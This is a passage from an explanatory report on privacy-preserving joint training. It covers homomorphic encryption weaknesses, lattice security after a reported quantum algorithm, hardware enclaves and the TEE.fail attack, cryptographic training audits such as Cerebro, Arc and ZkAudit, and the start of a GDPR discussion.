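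Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues replied in *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*. All four list an affiliation with Duality, the company behind the cancer study, and one, Micciancio, helped discover the original attack. They argue that Guo and colleagues misused the library by declaring one calculation and running another. They say security should hold for a declared calculation, because covering every possible one would require impractically large parameters.

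Both sides are right about the mathematics, but the reply is less reassuring for joint training, because key holders decrypt blindly and have to trust the server to run the declared calculation. Proofs of correct computation could remove the need for that trust, but they take a lot of computing time. Switching to an encryption scheme with exact results doesn't solve the problem. Alexandru and colleagues note that wrong calculations can cause decryption errors in those schemes, which also expose the key.

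Attacks have continued. Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026), in *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes*, proved that the basic versions of all the common schemes fail the general security definition if they allow additions without bootstrapping immediately afterwards. They also recovered the full key of DE-CKKS, a variant that OpenFHE supports, within hours on a laptop. To reduce user mistakes, Bultel, Checri and colleagues (2025) devised a method that tracks how errors depend on each other and sets the parameters automatically. Some libraries only warn users; Microsoft's SEAL, for example, advises against sharing decrypted CKKS results.

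### Lattice security after November 2026

If users avoid all these mistakes, the security of CKKS rests on a problem called ring learning with errors (Ring-LWE). An attacker knows a public number (41,236 in the toy version) and the result of multiplying it by the secret key and adding a little noise, and has to find the key. In the real scheme, each of these numbers is a long list of coefficients, with an algebraic structure that speeds up multiplication and makes the packing possible. Cryptographers describe such problems geometrically, as searches in a regular grid of points called a lattice, and had expected them to resist quantum computers.

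On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by AI, that exploits this structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers that reviews such incidents, the number of steps grows roughly as

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where n is the length of each list, k is the number of lists that make up the key, and poly(k) is some fixed polynomial in k. Doubling n from 32,768 to 65,536 roughly doubles the exponent for earlier attacks. For the new algorithm, with k fixed, it raises the exponent by only about 14 per cent. Longer lists therefore add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

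The algorithm does not break any encryption in use today. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the new American encryption standards, and older attacks on them still need much less computation. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use the standards to change nothing for now. Aaronson (2026) was more worried in *Now It Can Be Told*, a post written just before the paper appeared. He concluded that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, and noted that researchers often improve impractical algorithms.

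In principle, CKKS is more exposed than the standards. The standards keep n at 256 and gain security by raising k. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update by Aaronson, who notes that the computation required grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, which corresponds to k. That protects the standards to some extent, but CKKS has k = 1 and relies on a very large n. However, the sizes of the modulus and the noise also matter a great deal, and both are very different in CKKS. CIRG and Ryan assess only the standards, so it is still unknown how much computation an attack on homomorphic encryption would need at the sizes used in practice.

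Attacks that run on ordinary computers have also advanced in theory. CIRG mentions slightly faster ones that follow from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain problems are. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), which Smart prompted ChatGPT to write, derives such an attack on Ring-LWE for keys made of zeros and ones, but it gives an advantage only at astronomical sizes. Anthropic reported no improvement in ordinary attacks on mainstream lattice systems. In July, its model had broken a small test version of HAWK, a proposed lattice signature scheme, in under four hours on one server. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that this attack does not extend to lattice cryptography in general.

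Machine-learning attacks are a nearer concern for some parameter choices. *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training models to recover keys, which works when most of the key's entries are zero. Some CKKS systems use such sparse keys because they reduce the computation needed for bootstrapping. Denser keys avoid this attack but slow the training of the shared model.

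If the quantum attack improves, homomorphic encryption could fall back on lattices without special structure. Anthropic's other results strengthen confidence in these lattices, and CIRG counts that as meaningful evidence. But encrypted values would take up much more space. CKKS stores 32,768 values in two lists of 65,536 coefficients, or four coefficients per value. The simplest unstructured scheme of the same dimension needs about 65,537 per value, roughly 16,000 times as many. Better packing would remove much of this overhead, but training already takes days per run and has little room for any increase.

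Hospitals also have to consider how long their data will stay sensitive. EconoTimes' *Andreessen Horowitz Says Anthropic Result Does Not Change Current Security Estimates* (2026) reports the investment firm's warning that attackers could record encrypted data now and decrypt it once better methods and machines exist. A genome stays sensitive for the lifetimes of the patient and their children. The risk is greater with the cancer study's layout than with FAMHE, which keeps the records in the hospital. With secret sharing, no future computer could recover the data from a single share.

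## Hardware enclaves as the alternative to encryption

Many organisations avoid the slowdown of encrypted training and its reliance on unproven mathematics by using an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The data stay encrypted in transit and in storage. The processor decrypts them only inside its protected area and trains on them there at close to normal speed. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary training software runs inside it unchanged. The processor encrypts everything it writes to main memory and keeps the keys from the cloud firm's software. With NVIDIA's recent GPUs, the protected area also covers the GPU, which does most of the training.

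### How two companies check a machine they don't own

Suppose Companies A and B want to train a model on their combined data, using a machine in a third firm's data centre. Before either sends a record, it needs proof, called attestation, that the machine is a real enclave and runs the program they agreed on. *πCreds* (2026) explains that attestation relies on a signing key that the chip maker builds into each processor, and that the processor signs a statement of what code it has loaded.

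1. A and B agree on the training program, including what it may release and to whom. Each builds the program from its source code and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The cloud firm starts the program in an enclave. The processor computes the hash of what it has loaded, which engineers call the measurement.
3. The program creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the enclave. Company A sends a random number. The processor then signs a report that contains the measurement, the enclave's public key, A's random number and the version of the chip's own software. The GPU signs a separate report about itself.
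4. A checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that the measurement matches its own hash, and that its random number is there, which rules out an old report. B does the same.
5. Each company encrypts its data so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The cloud firm passes them on without being able to read them.
6. The program trains the model and sends it, encrypted, to A and B.

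If the cloud firm changed the program to save a copy of the data, the measurement would change and both companies would refuse to send anything. The program can also check the data for duplicates or implausible values, which would be slow on secret shares. Attestation shows only which program is running, so A and B still have to read the code for mistakes, as MELLODDY's partners did. The finished model can also leak its training data, like any other model.

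### What the protection costs

For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at the company Confidential.ai, trained models on a machine with eight B200 GPUs, first with confidential computing on and then with it off.

| Model | Step without protection (s) | Step with protection (s) | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 | 15.8 | 13% |
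| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 | 18.0 | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, of which each token uses only some | 2.16 | 2.40 | 11% |

The arithmetic was as fast as before, and all the added time came from encrypting the numbers that the GPUs send each other. Secret-shared training is at least a hundred times slower than ordinary training, and Felid is much slower than that. At 13 per cent extra computing time, the protection would have added about $155,000 to MELLODDY's third-year computing bill.

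These figures are for a single machine, and large training runs use many. With the protection on, network cards can't read GPU memory directly, so data for other machines must first pass through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how this affects performance.

Older results were much worse. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on four protected GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a 2019 language model. The GPUs combined gradients by passing pieces around a ring, which takes six hops with four GPUs, and each hop needs encryption and decryption. GPT-2-XL sent many small pieces, and bundling them into larger ones cut its slowdown to about threefold. NVIDIA has also offered a mode that avoids this overhead by leaving the links between GPUs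 unencrypted. A reply on its developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could then expose the data, but adds that equipment for reading those links is probably hard to get.

### Google's keyboard models

Google now trains language models for Gboard, its phone keyboard, in enclaves. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced the system in October 2026, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe it in a paper of the same title. The data come from millions of phones, but a group of hospitals could use the same design.

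In Google's earlier system, phones computed model updates and the server combined them under secure aggregation. Daly and colleagues report that phones could only handle small models and had to be charging, on Wi-Fi and available when a round needed them. Over 38 days of training a Japanese model, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million received one but never finished. The most serious limit for data governance was that phone owners could, with a lot of effort, inspect the software on their phones but could not inspect what the server did. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, add that a basic system of this kind could offer differential privacy only by adding excessive noise on every phone or by assuming an honest service provider.

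In the new system, each phone encrypts its training text and uploads it once. The keys come from a key service that runs in enclaves. The phone attaches an access policy, which contains the full text of the training program and the hashes of the software that will run it. Before uploading, the phone checks that Google has entered both the policy and the key service's software in a public log. The key service then gives decryption keys only to an enclave whose attestation matches the policy. That enclave trains the model, sharing the work with other enclaves it has checked in the same way, and releases only results with noise added.

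Anyone can read the log, even without owning a Gboard phone. An outsider can rebuild the software from its published source, compare the hashes, and check how the program adds noise and the limit it sets on privacy loss. Google does not publish the settings it loads at runtime, or any proprietary steps that prepare a single user's data. The published program shows where these enter, so an auditor can check that the noise still covers them. The staff running the job can see which uploads each round uses, but not their contents.

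The key service also prevents Google from repeating a step to reduce the noise. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. The key service lets it resume only from a state saved in rounds 200 to 205. If it could go back to round 190, it would release the model for round 200 a second time with different noise, and averaging the two copies would remove some of the noise.

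This design stops two of the attacks on secure aggregation. Phones no longer receive a model to train, so a server can't send some of them an altered copy. The program adds all the noise, so fake participants can't reduce it.

It also needs less noise. Training an English model took 5,000 rounds of 6,500 uploads each, so 11.8 million uploads were used 32.5 million times in total. Because the program had all the uploads available, it could use each one at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Under the old system, a phone might have taken part eight times, only 561 rounds apart. As a result, the noise level needed for the same guarantee fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

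Google then compared the models on live users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The new model matched the old one on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions. It took three weeks to train instead of two months and used a third as much privacy budget. With δ at one in ten billion, the standard conversion gives an ε of about 4.7 for the new model, compared with 8.3 for the old one.

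So far the system has trained only models of up to 10 million parameters, without GPUs. Google's 2024 definition of federated learning requires that data owners control which programs may use their data, but no longer that the data stay with them. With this system, phones send the text itself instead of model updates, so a broken enclave would expose much more.

### A thousand-dollar attack

In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security firm disclosed an attack that broke enclaves made by Intel and AMD (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). They put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's memory module and its slot, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The team built theirs for less than $1,000, using only second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering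 iron.

These processors are vulnerable because they encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. When a processor signs an attestation report, it works through a secret number a few bits at a time and fetches a table entry for each group. Suppose the table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3, whose ciphertexts begin with K, R, D and W. An attacker who has matched these to the entries and then sees D, R, W knows the secret number starts 2, 1, 3, or 10 01 11 in binary. With the whole number and the finished signature, the attacker can calculate the signing key.

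The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. A cloud firm has both, and so might a dishonest employee. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With one such key, an attacker can sign a report for any program on any computer. In the example of Companies A and B, the report would carry the right measurement, and both companies would send their data to an unprotected machine. The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer while their programs ran unprotected. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, despite a recent feature that hides its ciphertext from the cloud firm's software.

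Neither AMD nor Intel offered a fix. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks and that it plans no countermeasures. Intel keeps to the same position in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with an Intel article by Kodalapura, which lists protection against simple physical attacks "such as memory probing" among the aims of TDX. According to Intel (2025), a mode on its recent processors that detects memory tampering helps against a related attack that redirects memory addresses. The mode doesn't stop an attacker who only reads memory.

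Software updates can't change how a processor encrypts its memory. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because they varied the encryption with every write, but they could protect only 512 MB. Server chips dropped this variation so that they could protect up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

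Newer chips may help, but there is little public evidence that they do. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" for its EPYC 9006 processors, known as Venice, but does not explain what they are or whether the encryption is still deterministic. Companies continue to build on the generation that Chuang and colleagues attacked. Google's first confidential version of its own AI chips, announced in November 2026, relies on that generation, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*.

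Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious cloud firm interferes with memory routing while an AMD server starts up. The attack works every time, gives the firm full access to protected memory and can forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) uses software alone to extract the secret from which an older generation of AMD processors derives its attestation keys. A cloud firm can also watch which parts of memory a program uses, and Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) leaves it to programmers to write software whose memory use reveals nothing. This would be hard for a drug company, because fast software skips the zeros in a compound's fingerprint, which would reveal the pattern of zeros that MELLODDY's masks had to hide.

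### Chip makers, server operators and mathematics

*How Google is Making Private AI Practical with Homomorphic Encryption* (Kun, 2026) contrasts hardware-based protection with "purely cryptographic" guarantees. The two methods depend on different people and fail in different ways.

| Method | What must hold | Who could read the data | Slowdown in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The chip keeps its secrets | The chip maker, anyone with physical access, or someone who finds a software flaw | 11–24% on one recent machine |
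| Secret sharing | The servers don't combine their shares | Enough colluding operators, or a cloud firm that hosts them all | At least 100-fold |
| Homomorphic encryption | A lattice problem stays hard | Whoever controls enough of the key, or someone who solves the problem | About 100,000-fold for Felid |

It is hard to avoid trusting the chip maker. A maker could certify a signing key for a processor that doesn't exist, and reports signed with that key would pass every check in the two companies' example. Outsiders also can't inspect much of the design. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the only open-source part of NVIDIA's system is the software module that controls the GPU. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, which matters to a European hospital worried about a foreign government giving orders to the chip maker.

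Physical access is a more immediate problem, because the cloud firm has it and the enclave is supposed to make trust in that firm unnecessary. An enclave still makes misuse harder, since an administrator who can normally copy a machine's memory remotely would need to find a software flaw or open the server. Google's system has the same limit, because its key service releases keys based on attestation reports, and a forged report could in principle unlock users' text. Daly and colleagues promise protection against the people who start a training job, whom they distinguish from the owners of the machines. The machines are presumably in Google's own data centres, so protection against Google itself depends on Google not tampering with its hardware.

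Customers can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from listed processors in known data centres. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have started to do this. A key stolen from an unlisted chip would then be useless, but the customer again has to rely on the data centre owner's contract and reputation. Companies A and B would need to include the list of machines and the right to inspect them in their agreement with the cloud firm.

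Enclaves can also supplement the other methods. Two secret-sharing servers could each run in an enclave, on chips from different makers, so that a cloud firm hosting both would have to break both enclaves to read the data. The enclaves would add little to the hundredfold slowdown from secret sharing. Hospitals could also train on their own records and use an enclave only to combine the updates, as Meta's Papaya system does for phones. Anyone who broke that enclave would get the updates but not the records themselves.

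## Cerebro and Arc, which audit training that nobody can see

Encryption hides training data from regulators and courts as well as from rivals. If a joint credit model unfairly rejects loan applications, or a joint fraud model misses one gang's payments, somebody has to find out which data caused the problem, even though no one has seen all the data.

The parties could appoint an independent auditor who may read everything, but the auditor would then hold the pooled database they were trying to avoid. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the auditor sees only what the parties hand over at the time of the audit. A bank that trained on falsified records could hand over clean ones, and the auditor would have nothing to compare them with. An honest bank that had corrected its records since the training could distort the result by accident.

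Keeping the original secret shares on the MPC computers would prevent such a swap. But complaints can arrive years after training, from thousands of customers. MPC slows down badly as the number of parties grows, and long-lived shares need regular refreshing. Lycklama and colleagues therefore consider it generally infeasible to keep a large MPC system running that long.

### Conditions for releasing a model

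Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2021) addressed part of the problem in *Cerebro*, a platform for joint training under MPC. The parties can agree beforehand on a condition for releasing the model. If the finished model doesn't meet the condition, everyone receives zeros instead of its parameters.

In the simplest version, a bank enters a test set and a minimum accuracy, and the computers test the hidden model before anyone sees it. Another version deals with rivalry. Let a be a bank's accuracy with its own model, b its accuracy with the joint model, and x a factor that the banks agree on. Bank i allows the release only if, for every other bank j,

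bⱼ − aⱼ < x × (bᵢ − aᵢ).

Suppose x is 2, and Bank A would gain 4 percentage points while Bank B would gain 12. Since 12 is more than twice 4, nobody gets the model. However, each bank supplies its own value of a, so Bank B could overstate how good its old model was to make its gain look small. The banks could prevent this by testing the old models under MPC as well.

Checking such conditions takes little computing time. Zheng and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 27,000 records in about an hour, and checking its accuracy took another 257 seconds. Those times assume honest-but-curious parties. Protecting against malicious parties made the same kind of training 61 to 3,300 times slower, depending on the protocol.

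### Committing to the data

An accuracy test will not catch a backdoor like the one in the fraud example, so Cerebro also lets the parties investigate after the release. Before training, each party signs and publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes its data without revealing them. The party mixes a secret random number into the fingerprint so that nobody can guess a record, compute its fingerprint and compare the two. The computers then check under MPC that the data each party enters match its commitment.

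If the model later behaves suspiciously, the parties agree on an audit function, such as a search for training records that resemble the input that triggered the behaviour. An outside auditor runs a separate two-party MPC with each party. The party enters its data again, the program checks the data against the commitment and runs the function, and the auditor sees only the result. The auditor can identify any party that enters different data or drops out. Zheng and colleagues assume that the auditor is honest-but-curious and does not collude with any party.

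For a table of 27,000 records with 23 fields, making and signing the commitment took 24.4 seconds. Checking it under MPC took 2.23 hours when many numbers were checked at once, and about 4.5 days otherwise. Because Cerebro examines one party's data at a time, it can't check properties of the combined data. It also doesn't link an audit to a particular prediction, which a customer with a complaint needs.

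### How Arc checks a commitment

Lycklama and colleagues at ETH Zurich, Intel Labs and EPFL built Arc to make that link. It depends on a much faster check that uses a single commitment for a whole dataset, while the fast method in Cerebro needs a separate commitment for every number.

Suppose a bank's dataset consists of the numbers 3, 5 and 2. Arc treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial,

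g(z) = 3z + 5z² + 2z³,

and the bank publishes one commitment to it. For a check, the bank enters its data as secret shares. Only then do the computers draw a random number, say 4, and calculate g(4) = 3 × 4 + 5 × 16 + 2 × 64 = 220. They need no messages for this, since the multipliers are public. They reveal the 220, and the bank has to prove that the polynomial it committed to also equals 220 at that point. If the bank had entered 3, 5 and 1, the computers would have got 156, and the bank could not have proved that.

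A bank that knew the 4 in advance could cheat by entering 7, 4 and 2, which also give 220, so the computers draw the number afterwards. Arc draws it from a range so large (about 76 digits) that a lucky match is practically impossible. The real protocol also adds a secret random number to the result, because 220 alone would reveal something about the data.

### From training to a receipt

Suppose Banks A, B and C train a credit model with Arc, and Bank A will own the result.

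1. Each bank commits to its data and enters them as shares. The computers check that the two match.
2. The computers train the model under MPC. They commit to the model and to the random numbers used in training, since a party that controlled the order of the records could influence the outcome. Then they jointly sign all the commitments.
3. Each bank checks that its own commitment is on the list and signs the list.
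4. Bank A receives the model, the commitments and the signatures, which together form a training receipt.
5. When a customer asks for a prediction, the computers check Bank A's model against the receipt and run it. They add commitments to the customer's data and to the answer, and the computers and Bank A sign again. The customer checks every signature before accepting.

The customer's receipt takes up 720 bytes, about as much as a paragraph of text, however large the model or the training data.

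### A refused loan

An applicant asks Bank A for a loan, the model predicts that she would default, and she receives a refusal and a receipt. (Arc gives the prediction only to the customer, so a real lender would need to receive it too.) She wants to know which training records led to the decision.

She publishes the receipt, names the audit she wants, and enters her application and the refusal as shares into a new MPC. The computers verify the signatures and check that the audit is on the list of permitted ones. They also check her entries against the receipt, so nobody can audit a prediction that the model never made. Next Bank A enters the model and all three banks enter their training data again, and the computers check each entry. If Bank B's data do not match its commitment, the computers stop and name Bank B. They first use a fast protocol that can't tell who broke it off. If somebody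 does, they start again with a slower one that can, and the commitments ensure that the inputs are the same. (Arc has no such protection during training, when a party can still abort without being named.)

The computers then compare the applicant with every training record, using the list of numbers that the model produces just before its output, and rank the records by similarity. They score each record by its influence on a vote among the K most similar ones. The score is a Shapley value, like those that could divide the proceeds of a joint model, but this voting rule has a direct formula, so nobody has to train a model for every group. With N records, where zᵢ is 1 if the outcome of the i-th most similar record matches the prediction and 0 otherwise,

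s_N = z_N / N, and sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + (zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁) / K × min(K, i) / i.

Here is the calculation for four records and K = 2.

| Similarity rank | Owner | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bank B | Defaulted | +0.33 |
| 2 | Bank A | Repaid | −0.17 |
| 3 | Bank B | Defaulted | +0.33 |
| 4 | Bank C | Repaid | 0 |

The scores add up to 0.5, the share of the two most similar customers who defaulted. Two of Bank B's records counted most towards the refusal.

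| Who | What they learn from the audit |
|---|---|
| The applicant | The rank, position in the data and score of every training record, but not its contents |
| Bank A | That somebody requested this audit, and for which of its predictions, since it signed the receipt |
| Banks B and C | That somebody requested this audit of this model, but not the application or the scores |
| The audit computers | The same as Banks B and C, unless enough of them collude |

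If the applicant knows how many records each bank contributed, she can tell that the highest-scoring record is Bank B's, but she can't see whether it is wrong. Bank B doesn't learn that its records scored highest unless she tells it. She can only pursue the matter if the banks' contract obliges Bank B to look up the record and explain it, as with the hidden flags in the fraud trials. The scores also describe a vote among similar customers, which stands in for the credit model and may behave differently.

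Arc offers other audits that would often serve her better. One estimates how much each field of her application, such as income or age, contributed to the refusal. Another tests whether people who should be treated similarly would get the same answer, and gives only a yes or no. A third estimates which bank's data influenced the prediction by partly removing each bank's data from the model and checking whether the prediction weakens.

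### What Arc's checks cost

Lycklama and colleagues compared Arc with recomputing a standard hash of the data, SHA-3, under MPC, and with their adaptation of Cerebro's faster method. The table gives estimated times for three honest-but-curious computers on a local network. The times for the larger models are extrapolated from shorter runs.

| Model and data | Training under MPC | Arc's checks | Hash checks | Cerebro-style checks |
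|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on income data, 3,000 parameters | 2 minutes | 4.8 seconds | 9.1 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| LeNet on handwritten digits, 431,000 parameters | 2 hours | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22.5 hours |
| AlexNet variant on small photographs, 3.9 million parameters | 15.2 hours | 4.2 minutes | 9.8 hours | 1.1 weeks |
| BERT, fine-tuned on 2,500 text examples, 85 million parameters | 5.4 days | 11.1 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

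The claim that Arc is "up to 10,000 times faster" corresponds to the last row, where the Cerebro-style checks take 16 weeks, about 14,500 times as long as Arc's 11.1 minutes. Compared with hashing, Arc's checks are about 140 times faster on a local network. Arc doesn't shorten the training itself. With protection against malicious computers, fine-tuning BERT would take 4.2 weeks, plus 29 minutes for Arc's checks. Over a long-distance link, the Cerebro-style checks for BERT would take about 128 years, even without that protection.

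Storage differs even more. For the AlexNet variant, a customer would need 5 GB to store a Cerebro-style receipt, about seven million times the size of Arc's. A hash-based receipt takes 608 bytes, slightly less than Arc's.

The checks slow predictions more than they slow training. They take at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, from a few seconds for a small model to a few minutes for BERT, which is acceptable for a loan application but too slow for a card payment. An audit that explains which fields mattered can take far longer than a prediction, because the computers have to run the model on the whole training set for every combination of fields they try. Scoring the training records takes one pass over the data, and later audits can reuse most of that work.

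### Proving training that one organisation did alone

Arc's customers can trust that the training ran correctly because several computers did it together and at least one was honest. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which covers a company that holds all the data and trains alone. The company commits to its data, takes the order of training from a public source of random numbers, and trains the model. It publishes a commitment to the result and a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated each training step correctly. Anyone who wants an audit sends the company a function to run on the committed data and model, and the company returns the answer with another proof. No outside auditor is necessary, and anyone can check a proof in about ten milliseconds.

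Making the proofs takes much longer. One training step on one image with MobileNet v2, a compact image network, took between 47.5 and 328 seconds to prove, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues converted such times into cloud-computing prices.

| What the company proves | Cost |
|---|---|
| It fine-tuned an image model as stated, with accuracy within 1 per cent of ordinary training | From $282 |
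| None of 1,020 training images resembles a copyright holder's image | $108 |
| A recommendation system does not push a given item down its rankings | $0.42 for a rough estimate, $10.59 for a precise one |
| How recommendations would change if the training inputs were different | $8,456, because it requires training twice |

The price is low because the models are small. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture. For joint training, its main limitation is that the company that trains the model reads all the data. The two approaches can be combined. When one trusted machine trains on readable data, Arc accepts a proof of this kind instead of the computers' signature.

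### Proofs and spot checks since 2025

Bankers often prefer decision trees to neural networks for tables of customer data. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), two of whose authors work at JPMorgan, shows how to prove that a model was trained correctly with XGBoost, a popular program that builds hundreds of small trees in sequence. The prover runs every training record through the finished trees, adds up the totals at each branch and shows that no other split would have been better. This avoids repeating the training inside the proof, and the prover can handle all the trees in parallel. The paper's version of XGBoost, which uses whole-number arithmetic, was within 1 per cent of the standard program's accuracy on three datasets, one of them about credit defaults.

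Training is much harder to prove for language models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of the field, reports that VeriLoRA, which proves the fine-tuning of a small add-on to models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, takes 122 to 249 seconds per training step on one data-centre GPU. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, and proving 1,000 steps would take about one and a half to three days. VFT, another system for fine-tuning, takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs. Much of the work comes from accounting for every intermediate value. For a model of 7 billion parameters, a single step goes through about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total.

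Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *zkLLMPoT* by proving how a model performs instead of how it was trained. The auditor chooses test texts only after the company has committed to its model, so the company can't tune the model to them. The company then proves the model's score on those texts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, regardless of how long training had lasted. The auditor learns whether the model performs as promised but nothing about which data it was trained on. The company sees the test texts, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version.

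Spot checks need even less computation. In *OVIG* (2026), a provider commits to evidence from every stage of training, and a committee then repeats a few stages, chosen at random after the commitment. If the provider falsified 5 per cent of the stages and the committee repeated ten, the fraud would go undetected with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the provider falsified half of them, the probability would be about one in a thousand. But OVIG does not keep the data private in a dispute, and *ReplayAudit* (2026), a similar method for fine-tuning, shows the auditor the training batches it repeats, which would rule both out for hospitals. *OPFL* (2026) applies the idea to federated learning, with a committee that checks each party's local training under MPC and so never sees the data. MELLODDY's partners could have used it to check whether the others had trained as agreed, provided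 that enough of the committee was honest.

### Unchanged data can still be bad data

All these methods show that data stayed the same or that a calculation followed its rules, so a bank can commit to records of invented customers and still pass every later check. Zheng and colleagues, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, and *OPFL* all state that their methods can't prevent poisoning by a party that follows the rules but uses bad data.

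Honest data can also mislead a model. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (Liao, Li and Nadkarni, 2024) describes a skin-cancer detector that treated ruler marks as a sign of melanoma, because most photographs of malignant growths included a ruler. A doctor looking through the pictures could have spotted this in minutes. In joint training on encrypted images, nobody looks through all the pictures, so an audit finds the problem only if somebody thinks to check for it.

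A commitment also doesn't show whether a party had the right to use its data, or whether the data represent the people the model will be used on. A law can require companies to document both, but the documents have to come from people who saw the records. Some checks are possible before training. Lycklama and colleagues describe Holmes, which tests the statistical distribution of each party's data without revealing the data. It could flag a bank whose customers are all under 30, but not false data with a plausible distribution.

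### When a party says it has lost its data

An audit needs the original data, and a commitment is too short for anyone to rebuild the data from it. Liao and colleagues note that the parties therefore have to submit their data again. Years later, a bank might have deleted its data to save money, lost them in a merger or destroyed them to hide something, and an auditor can't tell which. Cerebro treats any party that is offline or breaks off an audit as malicious, and Arc identifies such a party. The applicant still doesn't get an answer, and the contract determines whether the bank is penalised.

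A bank may also have to delete data for a good reason, such as a customer's request. Arc uses one commitment for the bank's whole dataset, so removing a single record makes the check fail, and the honest bank looks the same as one that has swapped its data. The parties could leave an encrypted copy with a custodian and split the decryption key among themselves. That would make the data harder to lose, but would also create another store of sensitive records to protect.

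### Who decides which audits to allow

Audits answer questions about the training data, so their answers can reveal some of it. Suppose somebody wants to know whether a neighbour was a customer of one of the three banks. They could apply for loans with the neighbour's details, changing one detail slightly each time, and request the record scores after every refusal. If the same record always ranked first, the neighbour would probably be in the data. Arc's rule that audits must concern real predictions would not prevent this, because the person could submit real applications. Adding noise to the scores would hide the neighbour better but give honest applicants less reliable answers. The yes-or-no fairness test reveals much less, and so does naming a bank instead of a record.

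Somebody therefore has to choose the permitted audits, and the parties who know most about the risks also have the most to hide. Arc fixes the list in advance, and its computers treat any other request as misbehaviour. If the banks write the list alone, they can leave out every audit that might embarrass them. Cerebro requires all the parties to agree on the audit function when the audit begins, so a guilty party can object. A company that uses ZkAudit can decline to answer. A regulator could require certain audits as a condition for using the model, but it would have to do so before training starts, because a bank that expects to be blamed is unlikely to agree to a new audit afterwards.

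## European data protection law and jointly trained models

Patients and bank customers are not party to the contracts between organisations that train a model together, so in the EU their protection comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. Much of the legal appeal of encrypted training therefore depends on the claim that a computer holding only unreadable numbers holds no personal data, a claim that courts and regulators accept only in part.

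### Shares and ciphertexts

The leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, arose from the rescue of Banco Popular Español in 2017, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments on compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the list that linked the two. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about this, according to Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found against the SRB. A lower court disagreed because Deloitte had no realistic or lawful way to identify the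 commenters, according to Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB*.

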